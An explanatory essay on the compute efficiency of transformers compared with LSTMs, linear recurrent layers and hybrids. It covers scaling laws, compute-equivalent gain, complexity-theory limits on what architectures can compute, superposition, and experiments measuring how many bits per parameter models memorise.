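# How compute-efficient transformers are, and why it matters for AI progress

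## What compute efficiency means and what transformers are compared with

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Researchers at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and developers soon adopted it for models that generate text of every kind. Compute efficiency is the performance a model delivers for a given amount of arithmetic, so if two methods produce equally good models, the one that needs less arithmetic is more efficient. Researchers and forecasters have described the transformer as unusually compute-efficient.

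Whether transformers are unusually efficient matters for understanding AI progress. If a large part of the past decade's gains came from one architecture that makes good use of big computers, then further gains depend on bigger computers or another such architecture. If the transformer is one of several adequate designs, its invention explains less of that progress, and replacing it would matter less. The claim is hard to assess as stated, because "efficient" can refer to several units and "unusually" to several comparisons.

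### How a transformer reads a sentence

Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Given the text "Marta put the kettle on the stove and waited for it to", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure measures the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, say "boil", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to raise that probability slightly. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

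A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the smaller of the two main models that Vaswani and colleagues built. The model adds a positional signal to each vector because attention alone ignores word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two things.

The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three new vectors, known as a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "it", the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

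$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose the scaled scores were 4 for "kettle" and 2 for "stove", with every other word negligible. The weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the vector for "it" would take in mostly information about the kettle. Real models are seldom this easy to interpret. The 512-number model runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, so that different heads can pick up different relations.

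The second step is the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information accumulates through the layers.

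*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that, in this arrangement, an attention head in layer 3 can draw on earlier tokens only as they stand at layer 3. If the network works out something useful about "kettle" in layer 10, a layer 3 head at a later token cannot use it, and the network may have to compute the same thing again. The transformer therefore sometimes does redundant work in exchange for processing all the tokens of a training text at once.

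### How an LSTM reads the same sentence

The best language models of 2012 were recurrent networks, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* recounts (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field). The main recurrent design was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At token $t$ it updates the memory $c$ by the rule

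$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that fix how much of each old entry survives. The input gate $i_t$ fixes how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters. A third gate controls how much of the memory the network passes on as $h_t$, the output from which it predicts the next token. The network computes all three gates from the current token and the previous output.

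An LSTM stores everything it retains from the text in one fixed-size vector, which it updates at each word. By the time it reads "it", the updates for the six intervening words may have overwritten what the vector held about the kettle. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it can access "kettle" in one step, but its memory use grows with the length of the text.

The other big difference is that an LSTM has to process tokens in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it must compute $h_1$ before $h_2$, and $h_2$ before $h_3$, so a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ sequential steps however many processors are available. A transformer processes every position at once during training, because the whole text is known in advance. It still has to generate new text one token at a time. Attention also compares every pair of positions, so the compute it requires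 grows as $n^2$.

Whether a transformer or a recurrent network needs less arithmetic depends on the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the vectors. With $d = 512$, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000 tokens. These are rough orders of growth that leave out the feed-forward layers, but they show that the transformer's design does not guarantee that it needs less arithmetic.

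### Counting arithmetic and measuring error

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For a transformer that uses all its parameters on every token, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

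Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much compute, which adds 4 more.

The largest models in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. The standard schedule was 250,000 training steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total (several passes over a dataset of 23 billion). So $C \approx 6 \times 1.5 \times 10^{9} \times 1.31 \times 10^{11}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 270 times as much.

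The formula $6ND$ leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so it works well for short contexts but substantially underestimates compute for very long ones. For a model with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, the omitted part adds about 5% when the model processes 1,024 tokens at a time. At around 19,000 tokens, it would equal everything the formula includes.

Loss is the average error of the model's predictions over a large sample of text, so lower is better. The error on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives 3.0. Loss can never reach zero, because no reader could predict every next word. Researchers call the unavoidable part the irreducible loss.

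Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and compute grow. A fitted formula for such a fall is a scaling law. Theirs for compute has the form

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.050$$

where $C_c$ is a fitted constant, $C$ is compute under near-ideal training conditions and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, so a loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.7. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, and the exponent sets its slope. Later studies often subtract the irreducible loss first and fit the line to the rest, which changes the exponent, so exponents from different papers are not directly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues concede that they have no solid theory of why any of these laws hold. They are summaries of measurements, and trust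 in them should weaken with distance from the measured range.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to judge how much better a loss of 2.7 is than a loss of 3.0, so researchers convert such differences into compute. If method A reaches some performance with compute $C$ and method B reaches the same performance with $C/f$, then B has a compute-equivalent gain of $f$ over A. For example, if an older design needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a newer one needs $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, the gain is 4.

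Many estimates of AI progress treat $f$ as a fixed number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, $f(C)$, because the gain can vary with compute. If B's scaling law has the same slope as A's, B's line is A's line shifted sideways, and the gain is constant. If B's slope is steeper, the gain grows with the compute budget.

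An invented case shows how fast this can happen. Let the reducible part of the loss (whatever lies above the irreducible part) fall as $C^{-0.06}$ for method A and as $C^{-0.08}$ for method B. To match A at compute $C$, method B then needs compute proportional to $C^{0.06/0.08} = C^{0.75}$, and the gain grows as $C^{0.25}$. Every ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by ten. Start it at 3 and set it beside a constant gain of 4:

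| Compute that method A uses | Compute needed with a constant gain of 4 | Scale-dependent gain | Compute needed with the scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 3 | $3.3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 300 | $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

A laboratory that tested both methods only at $10^{16}$ FLOP would pick the wrong one. Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer's gain over the LSTM is scale-dependent, so it matters greatly how steep the two lines are and over what range they have been measured.

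Researchers often have only published results for single models, not full curves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate the gain from an improvement in that situation. Researchers find a model with the improvement that outperforms a model without it, even though the second was trained with more compute, and divide the second model's training compute by the first's. This ratio is a lower bound on the gain because the first model did better than the second, rather than only matching it.

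The transformer's measured gain in compute efficiency depends on the model it is compared with, as the original transformer results show. In English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, using $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A convolutional network, ConvS2S, scored 25.16 using $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which implies that the transformer was at least 2.9 times as efficient. A group of ConvS2S models working together scored 26.36 using $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and compared with that group, the same transformer was at least 23 times as efficient.

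The measured efficiency gain also depends on how well the baseline was trained. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 image classifiers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. The figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training it earlier, after 62 passes over the data. The gain is undefined if method A levels off at a loss that method B easily beats, because no amount of compute lets A catch up.

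### Efficient per FLOP, parameter, token or hour

Compute-equivalent gain measures efficiency per FLOP. Efficiency can also be measured per parameter, which matters when memory is scarce or when the question is how much knowledge a network of a given size can store. Efficiency per training token, or data efficiency, matters when training text is scarce. Efficiency per chip-hour is closest to what developers pay for.

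A model design can be more parameter-efficient but less compute-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with recurrent transformers, which send the text through the same layer several times, reusing its parameters. The recurrent version did slightly better for a given number of parameters but slightly worse for a given number of FLOP, because each reuse takes more arithmetic without adding parameters.

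Data efficiency also varies with model size within one architecture. In the same study, the largest transformer needed almost 100 times fewer training tokens than the smallest to reach the same loss, but it used far more computation per token. Anyone claiming that transformers learn from little data therefore needs to specify the size of the models.

A FLOP count doesn't show how many hours a computation takes, because it doesn't measure how busy the chips are. A method that halves the arithmetic but leaves the processors idle three-quarters of the time will usually be slower than one that keeps them working. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, puts savings from better chip use in a separate category and treats them as just as important for cost as reductions in FLOP. One of its examples is FlashAttention, a way of arranging the attention calculation on a graphics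 processor, which Gundlach and colleagues also cite as saving time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Similarly, the LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, which makes it slower on parallel hardware, but a comparison per FLOP doesn't include that extra time.

### Four comparisons behind "unusually efficient"

When people call the transformer unusually efficient, they may be comparing it with earlier architectures, with current rivals, with the mathematical limit on efficiency, or with the brain and forecasters' expectations based on it. Evidence about one of these comparisons can be irrelevant to another.

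Gundlach and colleagues, the main proponents of comparing transformers with earlier designs, trained LSTMs and transformers side by side. They attribute most of the efficiency gain they can account for between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A writer in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, whose views are not necessarily the organisation's, finds the result suggestive but objects that it relies on extrapolating from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they cite earlier studies that found little change in scaling exponents between architectures.

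Transformers now compete with linear recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size memory, as an LSTM does, but can be trained on many tokens in parallel. They also compete with hybrid models, which mix these layers with attention. The usual argument for the transformer is that developers with a lot of money at stake keep choosing it. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this argument. It calls the transformer's dominance an opportunistic accident, arguing that transformers arrived early and were easy to train in parallel, and that investment followed. The essay cites a recurrent network without attention that apparently matched transformers of similar size, but acknowledges that there was no data yet for such a network at 70 billion parameters.

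That essay also compares transformers with what can be proved possible. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so there must be integers too large for it to divide in a single pass. The essay calls it astonishing that a design with so tight a limit can write working code. But the limit applies only to a single pass, and the essay notes that a model that writes out intermediate steps has less to compute at each one, which makes the result somewhat less surprising. Impressive performance under a constraint also does not show how close the design comes to the best possible one. Finding that out requires proving a bound, such as the number of facts that a given number of parameters can hold, and then measuring a trained model against it.

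Comparisons with the brain mix units the most. Some people compare parameters with synapses, others compare FLOP with estimates of the brain's processing, and the choice can change which looks more efficient. The transformer looks inefficient per token of text, because people surpass GPT-3's general reasoning without reading trillions of tokens, as the 2022 essay observes. Some forecasts of AI progress also used the brain as a yardstick. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. The Epoch AI newsletter endorses the criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software. But it also argues that better training data, rather than better architecture, may account for most of that progress. In that case, forecasters could have been badly wrong about software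 without being wrong about the transformer.

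## Mathematical results on what transformers can store and compute

Theorists can compare some architectures without training runs, by proving that a network of a given design can do a task with some choice of parameters, or that no choice would work. These proofs matter for efficiency because a design that lacks a compact way to do a task needs more memory, layers or tokens to do it.

### Why a fixed-size memory cannot reproduce arbitrary text

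If the fixed-size memory of an LSTM or a linear recurrent layer holds $b$ bits, it has at most $2^b$ possible states. Suppose the network reads a random string of $m$ bits and then has to repeat it. Its output depends only on its state at the end of reading, so if two strings lead to the same state, the network produces the same output for both and at least one is wrong. A memory of 20 bits has about a million states, and there are about a billion strings of 30 bits, so the network can repeat at most one string in 1,024. In general, the share it can repeat is at most $2^{b-m}$, however it is trained.

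Real models have far larger memories. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Three-quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, and the rest use attention. Each recurrent layer stores $30 \times 96 \times 192 = 552{,}960$ 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so one layer could hold at most about 530,000 random tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable. A model with a loss of 2.7 can encode it in about 3.9 bits per token ($2.7/\ln 2$), which raises the limit to 2.3 million tokens.

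The counting argument therefore rules out copying only when the text is much longer than most prompts. In experiments, recurrent models fail to recall items from far shorter texts, so the number of bits they can store can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that the network has to store each item before it sees the question, in a form that a simple read-out can recover.

A transformer avoids the limit by keeping the keys and values of every token. In one configuration that Merrill and colleagues use for comparison, full attention stores $2 \times 32 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ numbers per token in each layer. This store outgrows the recurrent layer's memory after 68 tokens. The number of comparisons between tokens grows faster than the store:

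| Tokens read | Attention store per layer | Pairs of tokens compared per head | Gated DeltaNet memory per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 1.06 MiB | 2,346 | 1.05 MiB |
| 1,024 | 16 MiB | 0.5 million | 1.05 MiB |
| 32,768 | 512 MiB | 537 million | 1.05 MiB |

Developers can shrink the store of keys and values. If groups of heads share their keys and values, the store at 32,768 tokens can fall to 128 MiB. Adding a sliding window, which keeps only the last 4,096 tokens, reduces it to 16 MiB. But a layer with a sliding window has bounded memory, so the counting argument applies to it too. Olmo 3, the transformer that serves as the baseline for Olmo Hybrid, uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers.

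### Tasks that need quadratic time

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, prove that if a popular conjecture is true, then for certain tasks no method can do what attention does without comparing every pair of tokens.

Alman and Yu study the tasks of finding the two most similar and the two least similar documents in a list of $n$. A vector of zeros and ones records which keywords each document contains. The obvious method, comparing every pair, takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. They prove that no algorithm finds the least similar pair in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, when the number of keywords is a suitable multiple of $\log n$. Finding the most similar pair is equally hard, though their proof needs more keywords. Finding an approximate answer is also hard.

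The conjecture, called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is roughly that no general method for finding values that satisfy a logical formula with $n$ variables is much faster than trying all $2^n$ combinations. Proving it would also prove the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon.

The bound covers every algorithm, so it applies to every architecture that runs in subquadratic time, including Mamba (another linear recurrent design) and fast approximations to attention. It doesn't rule out hybrid models, because even a few full attention layers make the running time quadratic.

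Alman and Yu also prove that a transformer can do a version of the task with a single attention head and a feed-forward layer before and after it. This transformer can determine whether any pair of documents is more similar than a given threshold. Their simplest construction checks for two documents with no keyword in common. It sets the attention score between two documents to $-3\ln n$ times the number of keywords they share. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so before normalization a pair with no shared keywords gets a weight of 1, and a pair with one shared keyword gets $1/n^3$.

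With 1,000 documents and 20 keywords, the proof guarantees that if a pair with no overlap exists, the output for some document is at least 1/1,001. If no such pair exists, every output is at most 1/50,000. The second feed-forward layer only has to distinguish these two cases.

This theorem is limited evidence that transformers are efficient. A program that loops over all pairs also takes quadratic time, so the theorem shows that attention's quadratic time is unavoidable on these tasks, but not that attention uses little compute. The bound applies only when $n$ is large enough, and it ignores constant factors, so a rival could need a hundredth of the arithmetic at every length without contradicting it. Transformers also can't solve every problem that takes quadratic time. Alman and Yu cite the problem Match3, which a textbook algorithm solves in quadratic time but a one-layer transformer cannot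 solve without a great many heads or very long vectors.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits step-by-step tracking

Some tasks need very little memory but many steps. For example, five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 5, and the ball ends up in position 2. If the same swaps happen in reverse order, it ends up in position 3. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to store the current one. An LSTM can store the arrangement and update it at each swap, however many swaps there are. A transformer takes in all the swaps at once and has to combine them in a fixed number of layers.

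Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit on what those layers can do. They assume that the network stores each number with on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a text of 2,048 tokens, 11 bits are enough to number every position. Under this assumption, a threshold circuit of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches some threshold. The problems that these circuits can solve, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, make up a class called TC0.

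Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC1, whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to $\log n$. Complexity theorists conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups correctly through sequences of swaps of every length.

How much this result matters in practice depends on how many layers a given length requires. Swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps need about 10 rounds and a million need about 20. Alman and Yu cite earlier work showing that transformers with depth proportional to $\log n$ can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough to track the cups. A model with several dozen layers might therefore have enough depth for quite long sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal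 caution that their limits are asymptotic and concern exact solutions. In a small test by Merrill and colleagues, trained transformers did much worse than the pairing method would allow, and their accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of swaps grew.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof doesn't cover a model that takes its own earlier output as input. If a transformer writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next pass only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement. The number of sequential steps then grows with the length of the written reasoning, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits how many swaps the model can track.

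Writing out the steps takes extra compute, though. At five tokens per arrangement, 1,000 swaps take 5,000 extra tokens. A transformer with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion FLOP per token, so the whole record takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. A suitable recurrent network could track the arrangement as it reads the swaps. Blank tokens give a transformer more room for parallel work, but they can't replace written steps. Merrill and colleagues describe a proof that a transformer padded with blank tokens still solves only problems in TC0.

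Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that there is a "parallelism tradeoff", meaning that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. If this held as stated, fast training would require accepting the transformer's weakness. Early linear recurrent designs, including Mamba, have the same TC0 limit. But later designs don't have this limit and still process tokens in parallel during training, and Merrill and colleagues now argue that transformers fall short of the best available tradeoff between parallelism and computational power.

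### Tasks that hybrids solve and their parent designs do not

Gated DeltaNet shows how a layer can track state without an LSTM's slow training. Its memory is a matrix $S$, which it updates at each token by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right) + v_t k_t^{T}$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The last term writes new content into memory, and the term in brackets changes what is already there. Take a memory with two slots, let $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ approach 1, and set $k_t = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The bracket becomes

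$$I - 2k_tk_t^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the contents of the two slots. Without the factor of 2, every entry of the matrix would be ½. The layer would then replace both contents with their average, and no later step could recover which was which. Merrill and colleagues call the version with the factor of 2 Gated DeltaNet "with negative eigenvalues", after the property of the matrix that makes swapping possible.

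A recurrent layer of this kind can track swaps but has a bounded memory, while attention has the opposite strength and weakness. Merrill and colleagues describe a task called state-based recall that requires both swap tracking and a large memory. The input is a long list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a sequence of swaps among the pointers. The output is the bit that the first pointer points to after all the swaps. Computer programs involve a similar problem whenever they swap variables and then use one to look something up in a list.

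Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid model can solve this task for lists and swap sequences of any length. Its recurrent layers can work out where the pointers end up, and attention can then look up the bit. The model can also fetch the five bits first and then swap them. A purely recurrent model fails because a long enough list exceeds its memory, while a transformer can't track long enough sequences of swaps, assuming again that NC1 is larger than TC0.

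Their next, more general theorem shows that a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1 if the input is followed by enough blank tokens. The proof uses computer scientist David Barrington's 1986 result that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a sequence of swaps of five objects. Attention layers do the translation and recurrent layers carry out the swaps. Padded hybrids can therefore evaluate any logical formula built from "and" and "or", which padded transformers cannot do if the same conjecture holds.

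These theorems count against the idea that the transformer is close to the best possible design. They show that a hybrid can do more tasks than a transformer, but not that the extra tasks matter for predicting ordinary text.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Other results concern how many features a network can store in its vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In superposition, a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. For example, a vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so some directions must overlap if the network stores more than 512 features.

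Two features can share a single number if positive values represent the first and negative values the second. If only one feature is present, the network can read it off exactly by setting values of the wrong sign to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, an error called interference. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that with sparse enough features this kind of read-out recovers almost all the variation in both. A purely linear read-out leaves at least half of it unexplained.

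*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks learn to store features in this way when the features are sparse. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so in principle as few as about $\log m$ neurons can represent $m$ features.

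A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, and that takes more room. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features. The naive solution gives each pair its own neuron, which takes about 500 billion neurons for a million features. In the paper's more efficient construction, each neuron checks whether at least two features in a random subset are present. The network detects a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If few features are present at a time, the errors mostly average out.

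Hänni and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons are enough, or 10,000 for a million features. But those factors can be huge. The proof for a simpler version of the task uses a width proportional to $(\log m)^8$, which is about 1.3 billion for a million features, before any constant. The construction may work with far fewer neurons than the proof requires, but the theorem doesn't establish how much a real network of a given size can compute.

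Adler and Shavit use another counting argument to set an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. Suppose a layer must be able to rearrange a million features in any order, depending on its parameters. There are $1{,}000{,}000!$ possible orders and each needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!)$ bits, or about 18.5 million. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.16 million parameters, or a square layer with 1,075 neurons. In general, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features for the problems they study. They also give a construction for pairwise ANDs that comes close to this bound. A network can therefore compute many more features than it has neurons, but not many more than it has parameters.

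These bounds are not specific to transformers. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to any model with adjustable parameters, including models that are not neural networks. The constructions in both papers use ordinary fully connected layers without attention. Transformers can benefit from superposition because their feed-forward layers are of this type, but other networks can use such layers too. Superposition may help explain why neural networks store so much, but it is not a reason to expect transformers to store more than other architectures.

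### From what a network can express to what it learns cheaply

All these theorems concern what a network can do with the right parameters. They don't estimate how much data or compute training would need to find those parameters. Alman and Yu argue that their solutions should not be hard to find because the weights are simple, but they don't test this with a training experiment.

There is some evidence that training can find solutions like those in the proofs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the pairwise ANDs in readable form, so training might only need to learn how to read them out. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the standard way. But a network may also solve a task differently from the proofs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a dense circuit for the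 same pairwise-AND problem and contrasts its efficiency with that of Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction.

Small tests by Merrill and colleagues link theory and training more directly. Their hybrid model learned state-based recall almost perfectly. Without negative eigenvalues, it got only 57% right at 128 swaps, where guessing would get about 50%. However, the training data helped the models learn by including programs that revealed intermediate states, and ordinary text seldom records each step so explicitly.

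Merrill and colleagues go further and argue that greater expressive power should make language models more efficient to train in general. They start from an existing explanation of scaling laws that treats language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks. Each token depends on exactly one task, and a few tasks are common while most are rare. A model learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens, so the loss falls smoothly as the model learns more tasks.

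They add three assumptions to this picture. Each task has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being inexpressible for an architecture, regardless of how common it is. A model may reduce its loss less on inexpressible tasks than on expressible ones. An inexpressible task may also need more parameters and more relevant tokens, because the model has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table.

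It follows that a more expressive architecture has a lower loss at every scale, as long as inexpressible tasks carry at least one of these penalties. Merrill and colleagues think their training results fit best if the only penalty is extra data. In that case, the part of the loss that more data can remove is larger by a factor

$$R = 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\left(\frac{T'}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

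than it would be if every task were expressible. $T$ and $T'$ are the numbers of relevant tokens needed for an expressible and an inexpressible task, and $\beta$ is the scaling exponent for data. To get back to the same loss, the model needs $R^{1/\beta}$ times as many training tokens.

If $\beta = 0.22$, a value they use in their own fits, and an inexpressible task needs 100 times as much data, the model needs 47% more tokens overall when 5% of tasks are inexpressible and 8% more when 1% are. Nobody has measured these quantities for real text, so the theory is consistent with a wide range of outcomes.

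The theory also assumes that common and rare tasks are equally likely to be inexpressible. If long chains of swaps occur mostly in rare tasks, hybrids gain less than the formula implies. The theory uses a single $\varepsilon$ for models of every size, although a transformer with more layers can track longer sequences.

In this theory, expressive power changes the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponent. The compute-equivalent gain is then roughly the same at every scale, unless the weaker architecture also has a higher irreducible loss. The theory therefore doesn't readily explain a scale-dependent gain like the one Gundlach and colleagues report for transformers over LSTMs.

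Merrill and colleagues say that their model is simplified and warn against relying on its exact numbers. One of their results may also contradict it. In language-model training, Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues scaled about as well as the full version, even though it tracked state much worse. They suggest that the weaker version may still be more expressive than a transformer in some way nobody has proved, or that the hybrid's advantage comes from something else, such as more stable training.

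## Small-scale tests of storage, copying and recall

The theorems don't establish how much a trained network stores or how reliably it finds a fact in its input. Researchers can measure both by inventing the training data, because they then know exactly how many bits it contains.

### Counting the bits a model has stored

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in ordinary English sentences. A program picks the facts at random, so a model has to store them rather than infer them. A birth city chosen from 200 carries $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits, and all of one person's attributes carry 47.6 bits. With a million people whose names are drawn from 160 million possible names, each name adds 7.3 bits, so the full set of biographies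 contains about 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li measure the model's loss only on the tokens that state facts, so correctly predicting "was born in" doesn't count. A model that gives the correct city a probability of 1/200, no better than chance, has stored nothing about it. If the probability is 50%, the model has stored 6.6 bits, and one bit of uncertainty remains. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. At that rate, the facts about the million people would fit into about 30 million parameters. With only 100 presentations, storage dropped to about 1 bit per parameter.

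Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, dispensed with language altogether. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The number of bits memorised is the information in the dataset minus what the model still needs to encode it:

$$\text{bits memorised} = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left(-\log_2 p\right)$$

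Here $N$ is the number of sequences, $S$ their length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $p$ the probability the model gives to the correct token. As the dataset grows, this quantity rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across all the models, capacity averaged between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83.

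Nobody has isolated why one method gives 2 bits per parameter and the other 3.6, but there are two likely reasons. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to use some of their parameters to learn English, which was not counted towards their capacity, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer, on a schedule that would present each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times. When they used 8 million sequences, which the model saw about 250 times each, it memorised some 45% less. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure from losses, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate from quantization (rounding the parameters to fewer bits). Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantization separately and found that rounding to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

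Other set-ups give different figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for a two-layer transformer that memorised a random table of integers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and gets only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range for language models and uses the link between size and stored facts to estimate how large closed models are. That range may be too narrow, given how much the measurements vary. Bits per parameter can reliably be used to compare architectures only when the task and the training are the same.

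### Storage in other architectures

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the transformer's design while keeping the biographies fixed. With 1,000 presentations per fact, the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about as much as the older GPT-2 design. So did a transformer with no feed-forward layers, which is surprising because many researchers had assumed that those layers hold the facts. With 100 presentations, however, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA, and removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

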